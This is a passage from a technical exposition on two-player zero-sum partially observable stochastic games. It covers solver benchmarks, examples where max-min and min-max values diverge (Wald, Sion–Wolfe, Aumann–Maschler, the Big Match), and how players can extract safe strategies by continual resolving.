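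On Recycling with seven stages, the three versions of PBVI gave values of 0.47 or 0.48, while HSVI ran out of time with bounds of −1.3 and 2.5. The results for Matching Pennies are easy to check by hand. Player 1 wins 2 if both coins show heads, wins 1 if both show tails and loses 1 otherwise. Playing heads with probability 2/5 guarantees player 1 an expected payoff of exactly 1/5 in each round. Five stages contain four rounds, since there is no earlier coin to guess at the first stage, so the correct value is 0.8. Two versions of PBVI returned this value. The third, which saves time by discarding sampled points, ran out of time with an estimate of 1.17.

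*ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, presents the first reduction of general zero-sum POSGs to ordinary stochastic games that preserves both the values and the equilibrium strategies. The resulting games are transition-independent, meaning each player controls their own part of the state. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Dibangoye, Sabatelli and Escudie, 2026) replaces the simultaneous choice at each stage with a sequence of choices for the planner, which makes the update linear and reduces its complexity from exponential to polynomial.

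### Conservative policy iteration

PBVI spends much of its time on occupancy states that good players would never reach. In October 2026, Escudie and colleagues proposed conservative policy iteration, which keeps one strategy for each player and improves it only where the two current strategies lead. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm follows both current strategies from the start to the last stage and records the occupancy states along the way.
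2. Going back through these states, it finds a better decision rule for each player by linear programming. The player's own later strategy stays fixed, and the opponent replies to it as well as possible.
3. It mixes the new decision rule into the old one with a small weight instead of replacing it. This is the conservative part.
4. It gives every action at least a small probability, so that no private history disappears from the occupancy state.

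Escudie and colleagues prove that the strategies converge to an equilibrium if the weights shrink at a suitable rate, the linear programs are solved exactly, and the search covers enough of the game. They do not say how many rounds this takes, and they list slow convergence as a limitation of the method.

The table compares conservative policy iteration with the 2025 version of PBVI and with CFR+. Each entry gives the running time, apparently in seconds, and then the exploitability, which measures how much a best-responding opponent could gain against the computed strategies. In MABC, two senders share a channel. HSVI finished none of these games.

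| Game | Stages | Conservative policy iteration | PBVI | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MABC | 10 | 100; 0.01 | 637; 0.01 | 380; 0.02 |
| MABC | 100 | 1,920; 0.03 | Out of time | 10,042; 0.2 |
| Matching Pennies | 50 | 217; 0 | Out of time | 718; 0.03 |
| Recycling | 10 | 505; 0.07 | 3,232; 0.06 | 1,249; 0.15 |
| Recycling | 100 | 4,180; 0.68 | Out of time | 13,087; 2 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 10 | 824; 0.24 | 956; 0.18 | 3,901; 0.3 |

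Conservative policy iteration is the fastest of the three in every row, and the only one to reach 100 stages with small errors in MABC. For Matching Pennies it returns a value of 10, which is correct for 50 rounds at 1/5 each. Its results for long games of Recycling are much less precise, with an exploitability of 0.68, or about 14% of the game's estimated value of 4.9. PBVI takes longer but finds slightly less exploitable strategies in Recycling and Adversarial Tiger with ten stages.

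The competing methods' results depend heavily on implementation. In the 2024 comparison, CFR+ ran out of memory on Recycling with five stages. The version of CFR+ in the 2026 comparison merges equivalent private histories, as the occupancy-state methods do, and completes 100 stages. Neither comparison includes the sequence-form linear program, which was the fastest method in most of the small games that Delage and colleagues tested.

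## When do max-min and min-max come apart?

Discounted games with finitely many states, actions and observations have equal max-min and min-max values if both players have perfect recall. The gaps in earlier examples came from banning randomisation or from a poor choice of the estimate $V$ or the set $\Gamma$. This section covers gaps between the values of the games themselves, which no better estimate can close. They can appear when the players have infinitely many actions, when a player lacks perfect recall, or when future payoffs are not discounted.

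### Compactness: naming the larger integer

Two players each name a positive integer, and whoever names the larger one wins 1 from the other. If the numbers are equal, nobody wins. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) traces this game to a 1945 paper by Abraham Wald.

Randomising does not protect the player who commits first. The probabilities in any distribution player 1 commits to add up to 1, so for any small $\epsilon > 0$ there is a number $t$ such that player 1 names something smaller with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. Player 2 can name $t$, which leaves player 1 with at most $-1+2\epsilon$. For example, if player 1 names each $n$ with probability $1/2^n$, player 2 can name 11, and player 1's expected payoff is about −0.9985. The max-min value is therefore −1, and by the same argument the min-max value is +1.

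The payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so Sion's theorem does not apply here only because neither set of mixed strategies is compact. Player 1 can keep moving probability to larger integers, but the resulting sequence does not converge to any strategy.

Sion's theorem requires only one of the two strategy sets to be compact, so limiting one player's numbers makes max-min equal min-max. For any limit $N$, the value is −1 if only player 1 is limited, because player 2 can name $N+1$. It is +1 if only player 2 is limited, and 0 if both are, because both then name $N$.

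Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, considers games that always end with one winner and one loser. A subgame is what remains when each player keeps only some of their pure strategies. Holzman shows that max-min equals min-max in a game and all its subgames exactly when none of the subgames is a copy of the larger-integer game. Steve Hanneke, Roi Livni and Shay Moran had proved this under an extra limit on the game's complexity. The theorem must include subgames because a game that contains a copy may still have a value. For example, if player 1 can also name "infinity", which beats every integer, the value is +1.

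### Continuity: the Sion–Wolfe game

Compact strategy sets are not enough if the payoff jumps. In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in which player 1 picks a number $x$ and player 2 a number $y$, both between 0 and 1. Player 1 receives

$$K(x,y)=\begin{cases}-1&\text{if }x<y<x+\tfrac12,\\[2pt]0&\text{if }y=x\text{ or }y=x+\tfrac12,\\[2pt]1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The game describes a battle on two fields. Each side has one unit of force, and $x$ and $y$ are the amounts they send to the first field. Player 2 also has half a unit stationed permanently on the second field. Player 1 gets −1 for losing both fields, 1 for winning one of them, and 0 for losing one and drawing the other.

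**The max-min value is 1/3.** Player 1 can guarantee 1/3 by choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. Player 2's best replies are $y=1$ and any $y$ strictly between 0 and 1/2, all of which give 1/3.

No strategy guarantees player 1 more than 1/3. Let $m$ be the probability that player 1 picks a number $x$ below 1/2. If $m$ is at most 1/3, player 2 replies with $y=1$, which beats or ties every $x \ge 1/2$, so player 1 gets at most $m$ on average. If $m$ is above 1/3, player 2 picks $y$ below 1/2 but close enough to it that $x<y$ still has probability above 1/3. Player 1 then loses with probability above 1/3 and gets less than 1/3 on average.

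**The min-max value is 3/7.** *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) gives an optimal strategy for player 2, which is to choose 1/4 with probability 1/7, 1/2 with probability 2/7 and 1 with probability 4/7.

| Player 1's reply | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3/7 |
| Between 0 and 1/4 | 1/7 |
| 1/4 | 2/7 |
| Between 1/4 and 1/2 | 3/7 |
| 1/2 | 1/7 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | −1/7 |
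| 1 | 3/7 |

To see that player 2 can't do better, take any strategy for player 2. Let $a$ be the probability that it picks a number below 1/2, $h$ the probability of exactly 1/2, $c$ the probability of a number strictly between 1/2 and 1, and $e$ the probability of 1. Player 1 has three useful replies:

| Player 1's reply | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | $a+h+c$ |
| 0 | at least $-a+c+e$ |
| Just below 1/2 | close to $a-h-c+e$ |

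Weighting these payoffs by 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 gives an average of at least $(3a+3h+5c+3e)/7$, which is never below 3/7. So one of the replies must give player 1 a payoff of at least 3/7, or as close to 3/7 as we like.

Player 1 can't guarantee 3/7 by committing to the same three replies with these weights, because the reply "just below 1/2" has to be closer to 1/2 than player 2's numbers. If player 1 commits to 0.49, player 2 can choose 0.495, and player 1's average falls to 1/7. Each player wants to be nearer to 1/2 than the other without reaching it, which is the larger-integer game in another form.

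Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that there is no such gap in mixed strategies if each player's pure strategies form a compact set and the payoff is continuous in both choices together. Jean Ville had proved this in 1938 for strategies that are numbers in an interval. The game still has a value if the payoff jumps, as long as it is upper semicontinuous everywhere or lower semicontinuous everywhere.

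The Sion–Wolfe payoff is neither, because a tie pays 0, between the payoffs of −1 and 1 on either side. Changing only the payoffs for ties gives the game a value. If player 1 wins all ties, choosing $x=1$ always wins and the value is 1. If player 2 wins all ties, the value is 0. Player 1 can guarantee 0 by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability, and player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by choosing 1/2 or 1 with equal probability.

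### Finite grids can hide the gap

A computer would normally approximate such a game by restricting both players to a grid. Every grid gives a finite game, which has a value, so the calculation doesn't show that the original game has none.

Aspect and Ewerhart divided the interval into $n$ equal steps. The value is 2/5, between 1/3 and 3/7, for every even $n \geq 4$, and 3/7 for every odd $n \geq 5$. When $n$ is odd, no two grid points are exactly 1/2 apart, so one of the two kinds of tie disappears. Restoring those ties in three different ways gives values of 1/3, 2/5 and 1/2. The value 1/2 is above even the min-max value of the original game, although the modified payoff approaches the original as the grid becomes finer.

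Khan and colleagues instead allow a more general kind of randomisation. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, meaning that for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Khan and colleagues require this only for finite lists. A player can then choose a number "just below 1/2" with certainty, even though each particular number has probability zero. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in such strategies.

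An equilibrium of this kind does not always give a zero-sum game a single value. In the Sion–Wolfe game, player 1's equilibrium payoff is 2/5 if both players can get equally close to 1/2, and 1/3 if player 2 can get closer. In the larger-integer game, player 1's equilibrium payoff can be any number from −1 to 1. These payoffs depend on which player can get closer or name larger numbers, which the game's description does not specify.

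### Perfect recall: teammates without a shared coin

Even a game with two actions per person can have a gap between max-min and min-max if one side cannot coordinate its random choices. Suppose player 1 is a team of two people in separate rooms. Each teammate and player 2 choose heads or tails. The team wins 1 if all three choices match, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the teammates choose heads independently with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The team wins with probability $pq$ if player 2 chooses heads and $(1-p)(1-q)$ if player 2 chooses tails. The product of these two probabilities is $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$, which is at most $1/16$, so the smaller of the two is at most $1/4$. The team can guarantee $1/4$ with $p=q=1/2$, so the max-min value is $1/4$.

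If player 2 commits first to playing heads with probability $r$, both teammates can choose the likelier side and win with probability $\max(r,1-r)$. Player 2 minimizes this probability by choosing $r=1/2$, so the min-max value is 1/2.

Max-min equals min-max if both teammates can see a coin flip that player 2 cannot. They both choose the side the coin lands on, so the team wins half the time whatever player 2 does.

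Von Neumann's theorem does not apply to the team without the coin because the payoff is not concave in the pair $(p,q)$. If player 2 mixes evenly, "both heads" and "both tails" each win with probability 1/2, but the average of these strategies, $p=q=1/2$, wins with probability only 1/4. With $k$ teammates, the max-min value is $1/2^k$, which is less than 0.001 for a team of ten, while the min-max value is still 1/2.

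A single player who chooses twice but forgets the first choice is in the same position. As in the earlier example of forgetting, a player using a behavioural strategy makes the two choices independently and can guarantee only 1/4. With a mixed strategy, the player randomly picks a plan for both choices before play, which correlates them as the shared coin did. The game therefore has a value of 1/2 in mixed strategies, but no value if player 1 is limited to behavioural ones. With perfect recall, Kuhn's theorem rules out this difference.

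Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller showed in 1997 that, in team games, the strategies that give the team its max-min value always form part of a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium therefore exists even when max-min and min-max differ. In the example, everyone tosses a fair coin and the team wins with probability 1/4. Neither teammate can improve on this alone, although both could gain by switching together to the same side. No other equilibrium gives the team more, because in every equilibrium player 2 plays a best reply to the team's strategies.

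Horák and Bošanský's pursuit game models several pursuers as player 1 and treats their joint move as a single choice, so they can randomise together as if they shared a coin. If they had to randomise separately, the one-stage game could have a gap between max-min and min-max, like the team's.

### What a value means without discounting

Without discounting, an endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so game theorists usually study the average reward per stage. Let $v_n$ be the value of the $n$-stage game when player 1 maximises this average. This value exists for every $n$ because the $n$-stage game is finite. Discounted games also have values, and multiplying them by $1-\gamma$ makes them comparable with $v_n$.

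Two separate questions arise as the game gets longer. One is whether $v_n$ settles down to a limit, and the other is whether the players can achieve that limit without knowing how long the game will last. A number $v$ is the uniform value if, for every $\epsilon>0$:

- player 1 has one strategy that guarantees an average of at least $v-\epsilon$ in every sufficiently long game;
- player 2 has one strategy that holds the average to at most $v+\epsilon$ in every sufficiently long game.

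If a uniform value exists, $v_n$ must converge to it. But $v_n$ can converge when there is no uniform value, as a version of the larger-integer game shows. Each player decides at every stage whether to stop. Stopping is permanent, and neither player sees what the other does. Until one player stops, the reward is 0. While only one has stopped, that player wins 1 from the other at every stage. Once both have stopped, whoever stopped later wins 1 at every stage, unless they stopped together.

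This game has only six states and two actions per player. The players' positions are symmetric, so $v_n=0$ for every $n$ and every discounted value is 0. If player 1 must use the same strategy whatever the length, player 2 can choose a stage $t$ so late that player 1 has almost certainly either stopped before $t$ or will never stop. By stopping at $t$, player 2 almost certainly wins every later stage, so player 1's average in a long enough game is close to −1. When the length is unknown, the max-min value (the most player 1 can guarantee uniformly) is −1, and the min-max value (the least to which player 2 can uniformly hold player 1) is +1.

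### Repeated games with one informed player

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began the study of long games with hidden information in the 1960s. In their repeated games, chance picks a state that never changes. The players then play the same stage over and over, and both see all the actions but not the rewards.

Suppose first that player 2 knows the state and player 1 does not. Let $p$ be the probability that player 1 gives to state A, and let $u(p)$ be the value of a single stage in which player 2 ignores the state. Aumann and Maschler proved that $v_n$ converges to the highest convex function that never exceeds $u$. Their informed player maximises, so their limit is the lowest concave function that is never below $u$, known as the concavification of $u$.

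The following payoffs, which adapt a standard example, show how this works. Player 1 has three actions, and player 2 goes left or right.

| Player 1's action | State A: left | State A: right | State B: left | State B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

If player 1 knows the state, they can avoid any loss with action 1 or 2, so $u(0)=u(1)=0$. At $p=1/2$, action 3 gives 0 on average whichever way player 2 goes, so $u(1/2)=0$. But at $p=3/4$, player 2 can go left, and then actions 2 and 3 both give −1 while action 1 gives −3. By symmetry, $u(1/4)=u(3/4)=-1$, and the graph of $u$ is shaped like a W.

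In the long run, player 2 therefore gains by revealing part of the state, but not by hiding or revealing it completely. Starting from $p=1/2$, player 2 goes left with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B, and then repeats that choice forever. Player 1 then assigns probability 3/4 to A after seeing left, and 1/4 after seeing right. Either way, player 1 gets at most −1 per stage. The convex function below the W is flat at −1 between 1/4 and 3/4, so the limit at $p=1/2$ is −1.

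In a single stage, player 2 can do better by using the state fully, going left in A and right in B, which gives $v_1=-2$, but this advantage cannot last. Each $v_n$ equals its min-max value, so we can assume that player 2 commits first and player 1 can compute the belief after every stage. The belief stays between 0 and 1, and its expected value after a stage equals its value before, so the expected squares of all its changes add up to at most $p(1-p)$. Starting from 1/2, the average change over $n$ stages is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or 0.005 per stage for 10,000 stages.

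In most stages, player 2 therefore acts almost the same way in both states, and player 1 can get nearly $u$ at the current belief. The beliefs across stages average to the starting belief, so the average of $u$ over them is at least the value there of the convex function below $u$.

Player 2's strategy in the example works for games of every length. Aumann and Maschler showed that player 1 also has a single strategy that works for all long games, even without knowing player 2's strategy. So a uniform value exists whenever one player knows the fixed state and the other has no private information.

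### When both players have something to hide

If both players have private information about the fixed state, the limit can exist even when the uniform value does not. Suppose each player has an independent private bit, as in the earlier bit-guessing game. Player 1's bit is 1 with probability $p$, and player 2's bit is 1 with probability $q$. Let $u(p,q)$ be the value of a stage in which both players ignore their own bits.

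Write $\operatorname{cav}_p$ for the lowest concave function of $p$ that is never below a given function, and $\operatorname{vex}_q$ for the highest convex function of $q$ that is never above it. Aumann and Maschler, working with Richard Stearns, found that the best uniform guarantees are

$$\text{max-min}=\operatorname{cav}_p\operatorname{vex}_q u,\qquad \text{min-max}=\operatorname{vex}_q\operatorname{cav}_p u.$$

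The order in which the players commit to strategies matters because each player would like to reveal information after the other has finished. The player who commits second can wait until the other's actions have almost stopped revealing anything, and only then decide how much to reveal.

A guessing game shows the difference. At each stage, player 2 makes two guesses: who has the 1 if the bits differ, and whether both bits are 0 or both are 1 if they are the same. At the same time, player 1 chooses "different" or "same". If player 1's choice is wrong, the reward is 0. If it is right, player 1 loses 1 when player 2's guess for that case is correct and wins 1 when it isn't.

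Suppose that neither player uses their own bit. If player 1 chooses "different", player 2's better guess gives player 1 an average of $-|p-q|$. If player 1 chooses "same", the average is $-|p+q-1|$. Player 1 picks the larger, so

$$u(p,q)=-\min\big(|p-q|,\;|p+q-1|\big)=-\tfrac12\,|P-Q|,$$

where $P=|2p-1|$ and $Q=|2q-1|$. These two numbers measure how much each player has revealed, from 0 when the bit could equally well be 0 or 1 to 1 when it is known. Player 1 loses half the difference, so player 1 wants both players to reveal the same amount and player 2 wants them to reveal different amounts.

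Each bit is initially equally likely to be 0 or 1. If player 1 commits first to revealing an amount $P$, player 2 reveals either everything or nothing, whichever is further from $P$. Player 1 does best with $P=1/2$, which gives a max-min value of −1/4. If player 2 commits first, player 1 can match whatever player 2 reveals, so the min-max value is 0. Because the two values differ, the game has no uniform value.

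The values of the finite games converge all the same. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1971 that $v_n$ always has a limit in these games, and that the limit is the only function $v$ that satisfies both

$$v=\operatorname{cav}_p\min(u,v)\qquad\text{and}\qquad v=\operatorname{vex}_q\max(u,v).$$

Broadly, player 1 has a reason to reveal more only where the current stage is worth less than $v$, and player 2 only where it is worth more. In the guessing game, the following function satisfies both equations:

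$$v=\begin{cases}-\tfrac18&\text{if }P\le\tfrac14\text{ and }Q\le\tfrac12,\\[2pt]-\tfrac12Q(1-Q)&\text{if }Q\ge\tfrac12\text{ and }P\le Q^2,\\[2pt]-\tfrac12P+\big(\sqrt P-\tfrac12\big)Q&\text{if }P\ge\tfrac14\text{ and }P\ge Q^2.\end{cases}$$

At the start, $P=Q=0$ and the limit is −1/8, halfway between max-min and min-max. Because both players know when the game will end, neither can outwait the other.

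The Mertens–Zamir equations can be hard to solve by hand. In *Splitting games over finite sets*, Koessler, Laclau and colleagues (2022) approximate the equations' solution with a similar transformation of finite matrices. They also study games in which the players control the movements of $p$ and $q$ directly instead of through actions.

### Changing states that both players see

If the state changes but both players always see it, a uniform value exists. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that $v_n$ converges in every finite stochastic game of this kind, and Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that the limit is a uniform value.

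The Big Match, which David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson analysed in 1968, shows why the second result is much harder. At each stage, player 2 chooses heads or tails and player 1 guesses which, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Play continues while player 1 guesses heads, but the first time player 1 guesses tails, the reward from that guess repeats forever.

The value is 1/2 for every length and discount factor. Player 2 can achieve it by tossing a fair coin at each stage. In the discounted game, player 1 can achieve it by guessing tails at each stage with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which is about 0.0099 when $\gamma=0.99$.

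This probability shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and no fixed probability works for all long games. If player 1 never guesses tails, player 2 always chooses tails and player 1 earns nothing. If player 1 guesses tails with any fixed positive probability, player 2 always chooses heads. Player 1 will eventually guess tails, be wrong, and earn nothing from then on.

Blackwell and Ferguson's solution uses player 2's past choices. Player 1 keeps track of $k$, the number of heads so far minus the number of tails, and guesses tails with probability $1/(k+N+1)^2$, where $N$ is a large fixed number. If player 2 chooses tails often, $k$ falls and player 1 becomes more likely to guess tails. If player 2 chooses heads often, player 1 earns rewards and becomes less likely to risk guessing tails. This strategy guarantees nearly 1/2 in all long games. Mertens and Neyman's strategies for general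 stochastic games likewise adjust to past rewards.

### Changing states that nobody sees

Mertens conjectured in 1986 that $v_n$ converges in every finite stochastic game, whatever the players observe. He also conjectured that if player 1 is better informed than player 2, player 1 can guarantee the limit uniformly. Bruno Ziliotto disproved both conjectures in 2016 with a game in which the players receive only public signals about the state.

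Values that don't converge are easier to produce with infinitely many actions. Suppose a game has a low state with reward 0 and a high state with reward 1, and both players see the current state. In the low state, player 1 chooses a probability $\alpha$. The game moves to the high state with probability $\alpha$ and gets stuck at reward 0 forever with probability $\alpha^2$. In the high state, player 2 chooses a probability $\beta$. The game moves to the low state with probability $\beta$ and gets stuck at reward 1 forever with probability $\beta^2$.

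Write $\lambda=1-\gamma$. A large $\alpha$ makes getting stuck more likely, while a small one means waiting longer at reward 0. When $\lambda$ is small, player 1's cost for leaving the low state is proportional to $c_1=\alpha+\lambda/\alpha$, and player 2's cost for leaving the high state is proportional to $c_2=\beta+\lambda/\beta$. The value from either state is approximately

$$\frac{c_2}{c_1+c_2}.$$

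Each player minimizes their own cost by choosing the probability $\sqrt\lambda$, which gives a cost of $2\sqrt\lambda$. If both can choose it, the value is close to 1/2. But suppose that player 2 can choose any probability up to 1/4, while player 1 can choose only 0 or a power of 1/4. When $\sqrt\lambda$ is a power of 1/4, player 1 can still choose it, and the value is still close to 1/2. When $\sqrt\lambda$ is twice a power of 1/4, player 1's lowest possible cost is $2.5\sqrt\lambda$, and the value is close to 4/9. Every discounted game here therefore has a value, but the values do not converge as $\lambda$ falls towards zero, because they keep oscillating between about 4/9 and 1/2.

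When the state is hidden, this can happen even with finitely many actions. The players can wait while the belief moves through a fixed sequence of points, and the risk of acting depends on the belief at that time. Choosing when to act therefore plays the same role as choosing $\alpha$ from a limited list. According to *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*, a uniform value can fail to exist even if the players observe only each other's actions.

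*Mertens conjectures in absorbing games with incomplete information* (Ziliotto, 2021) proves both conjectures for games in which the state can change at most once and each player receives one private signal at the start. In these games, the second conjecture requires the better-informed player to know everything the other knows. The guessing game with two private bits does not contradict the second conjecture, because neither player is better informed than the other. Ziliotto also proposes that the conjectures hold more widely if the hidden part of the state can never return to a value it has left.

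The 2026 paper on the Doeblin condition studies games where the state keeps changing but its past eventually stops mattering. The condition requires that, for every way of playing, there is a fixed belief that the players have a positive probability of coming close to after enough stages, whatever they believed at the start. Suppose, for example, that the players receive no signals and that at each stage the game redraws the state from a fixed distribution with probability 10%. The effect of the starting belief then shrinks by 10% per stage and falls below 1% of its original size after 44 stages.

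Under this condition, the game has a uniform value. The proof replaces the infinite set of beliefs with a finite grid, which gives an ordinary stochastic game to which Mertens and Neyman's theorem applies. Small errors in the belief would normally accumulate over a long game, but here the beliefs in the original game and the grid game repeatedly become close again. The grid game's uniform value, which an existing algorithm can compute, therefore approximates that of the original game.

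No algorithm can compute the uniform value exactly for all games that satisfy the condition. Without the condition, even approximating the value can be impossible, including when there is only one decision maker. Every POMDP has a uniform value, but Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can approximate it for all POMDPs in which the decision maker receives no observations.

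## Does solving each stage tell a player how to play?

In a one-sided POSG, solving each stage game is enough to determine how player 2 should play, but not how player 1 should. Player 1 can have many optimal stage strategies at the same belief, and some of them lose badly if player 2 has not followed the strategy used to compute that belief.

This problem does not arise in the simpler settings. In a POMDP, a decision maker who knows the exact value function can take any action that is best at the current belief. In Shapley's games, each player can use any optimal mixture in the matrix game for the current state.

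### An optimal guess that always loses

In sequential matching pennies, player 2 secretly picks heads or tails and player 1 then guesses. Player 2's optimal stage strategy is to toss a fair coin, so player 1 believes heads and tails are equally likely when guessing. The table shows player 1's expected payoffs, counted from the start of the game.

| Probability of guessing heads | Payoff at the 50-50 belief | Payoff if player 2 picked heads | Payoff if player 2 picked tails |
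|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Every row is optimal in the stage game at this belief, so player 1 could always guess tails. But a player 2 who expects this can win every time by picking heads.

Player 1 calculated the 50-50 belief by assuming that player 2 would toss a fair coin. Player 1 has observed nothing that supports this belief, and player 2 is free to do something else. Because max-min equals min-max, player 1 has some strategy that guarantees 0, but a guess that is optimal under the 50-50 belief may not be part of such a strategy.

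Choices that each belong to some optimal strategy for the whole game may also fail to form an optimal strategy together. In the left-or-right game with $\gamma=0.9$ and $K=1$, player 1 loses 1 if player 2 goes left in A or right in B. Player 1 then guesses the state, winning 1 if correct and losing 1 if not. From an even starting belief, the game is worth −0.5 to player 1, and the first two strategies below both guarantee that value.

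| Strategy | Guess A after left | Guess B after right | Guarantee in A | Guarantee in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Always | With probability 5/9 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Second | With probability 5/9 | Always | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Combined | Always | Always | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

If player 1 starts afresh at the second stage, they might follow the first strategy after left and the second after right. Player 2 can exploit this combined strategy by going right in A and left in B. Player 1's play after left has to fit with what they would have done after right, even though only one of the two happens.

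### Player 2 can play the stage solution

Player 2 knows their own past stage strategies, and these are exactly what player 1 is missing. Player 2 can therefore play as follows, starting from the initial belief, which both players know:

1. Solve the stage game at the current belief $b$, using $V$ for the later stages, and take an optimal stage strategy $\pi_2$.
2. Look at the state $s$ and draw an action from $\pi_2(\cdot\mid s)$.
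3. After seeing player 1's action $a_1$ and the observation $o$, compute the next belief $\tau(b,a_1,\pi_2,o)$ and return to step 1.

Player 1 may hold a different belief from the one in step 1, but it can't help player 1 do better against player 2's strategy, because the belief in step 1 is correct given how player 2 has played. In sequential matching pennies, the stage payoff is $|2q-1|$ when player 2 picks heads with probability $q$. Only $q=1/2$ minimises this payoff, so solving the stage is enough to rule out a predictable choice by player 2.

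This procedure holds player 1 to at most $V(b)$ from the initial belief $b$ if $V$ is min-justified, meaning that

$$(HV)(b)\le V(b)\quad\text{at every belief } b.$$

Suppose player 2 can keep player 1's total from the next stage on to at most $V$. An optimal stage strategy then keeps player 1's total from this stage on to at most $(HV)(b)$, which is no more than $V(b)$. To make this a proof for an endless game, suppose player 2 follows the procedure for $n$ stages and then plays arbitrarily. Player 1 can exceed $V(b)$ by at most $\gamma^n(U-L)$, where $L$ and $U$ are the smallest and largest possible totals, and this bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

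The exact value function is min-justified because $HV^*=V^*$, but an estimate may not be. If every reward is 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the estimate $V=0$ gives $HV=1$. Player 2 cannot hold player 1 to 0, since the discounted total is always 10.

If $HV$ exceeds $V$ by at most $\delta$ at every belief, we can repair $V$ by adding $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ to it everywhere. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this weakens player 2's guarantee by 1.

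### Player 1 has to keep a promise

Player 1 can play safely by remembering an alpha-vector $\rho$ as well as a belief. For each state, $\rho$ gives the payoff player 1 must still guarantee if the game is in that state. This method is called continual resolving because player 1 solves a new problem at every stage instead of storing a complete strategy. It comes from poker programs such as DeepStack.

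Let $\Gamma$ be a finite set of alpha-vectors that represents $V$. The first promise is the vector in $\Gamma$ with the highest value at the initial belief. At each stage, player 1 does the following:

1. Consider only the stage strategies $\pi_1$ and continuations $\bar\alpha$ that keep the promise in every state:
$$\mathrm{valcomp}(\pi_1,\bar\alpha)(s)\ge\rho(s)\quad\text{for all } s.$$
The continuations can be any weighted averages of vectors in $\Gamma$.
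2. Among these, choose the pair whose value composition is highest at the current belief.
3. Draw an action $a_1$ from $\pi_1$, play it and see the observation $o$.
4. Update the belief by assuming some stage strategy for player 2, such as an optimal one in the stage game.
5. Make $\alpha_{a_1,o}$, the continuation chosen for this action and observation, the new promise.

Steps 1 and 2 need only one linear program. It is player 1's program for the Bellman update with the extra constraint $v(s)\ge\rho(s)$ for each state.

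In sequential matching pennies, the first promise is 0 in the starting state. Player 1 has no real action to choose at the first stage, but must choose a continuation. Only an equal mix of "guess heads" and "guess tails" guarantees 0 whichever side player 2 picks, so the new promise is 0 in both states. To keep that promise at the second stage, player 1 must guess heads and tails with equal probability. "Always tails" is still optimal at the 50-50 belief, but it gives player 1 less than the promised 0 in the state where the coin shows heads.

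The left-or-right game shows how a promise connects two subgames. Suppose player 1 starts with a promise of −0.5 in both states. Let the continuation after left be worth $l$ in A and $-l$ in B, and the continuation after right be worth $-r$ in A and $r$ in B. Keeping the promise requires

$$-1+0.9\,l\ge-0.5,\quad -0.9\,r\ge-0.5,\quad -0.9\,l\ge-0.5,\quad -1+0.9\,r\ge-0.5.$$

The first two conditions cover left and right in A, and the last two cover left and right in B. Only $l=r=5/9$ satisfies all of them. If player 1 then sees left, the promise is $5/9$ in A and $-5/9$ in B, and player 1 can keep it only by guessing A with probability 7/9. If player 1 assumes that player 2 behaves the same way in both states, the belief is still 0.5, and any guess is consistent with that belief alone.

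Player 1 now uses the belief only to choose between strategies that all meet the guarantee, so a wrong belief might make player 1 miss a chance to do better but cannot break the guarantee.

### When player 1 can keep every promise

Continual resolving fails if no stage strategy satisfies step 1. To prevent this, $V$ must be max-justified by the set the promises come from. For every vector $\alpha$ in the set, there must be a stage strategy and continuations from the same set whose value composition is at least $\alpha$ in every state. In other words, player 1 can keep any promise for one stage by making new promises that they can also keep.

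A max-justified estimate cannot be too optimistic. Let $M$ be the largest value that any of the vectors assigns to any state. A player who achieves this value gets at most the largest reward, $r_{\max}$, now and $\gamma M$ later, so $M\le r_{\max}+\gamma M$. Therefore $M$ is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the largest total possible in the game.

Under this condition, player 1's strategy guarantees at least the first promise in every state, and so at least $V(b)$ from the initial belief $b$. The proof mirrors the one for player 2. If player 1 follows the procedure for $n$ stages and then plays at random, the payoff falls short of the promise by at most $\gamma^n(U-L)$. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is about 0.0005 after 100 stages.

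Max-justification constrains individual vectors, whereas min-justification constrains only the values of $V$ at beliefs. Player 1 needs the stricter condition because they cannot be sure of their belief.

### Strategies from the HSVI bounds

HSVI's lower bound is always max-justified by the set of all weighted averages of its alpha-vectors. The first vector records what player 1 guarantees by playing uniformly at random, and player 1 can secure those values by continuing to play at random. Each later vector is a value composition of vectors already available, so when the algorithm creates a vector, it also finds a way for player 1 to guarantee that vector's values.

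Player 1 can also keep an average of two promised vectors, but has to update the weights after each action. Suppose the two vectors have equal weight, and the strategies that keep them play action $a_1$ with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. Player 1 should then play $a_1$ with the average probability, 0.6. After $a_1$, the first strategy's continuation gets weight $0.45/0.6=0.75$ and the second's gets 0.25, because the first strategy was more likely to choose $a_1$.

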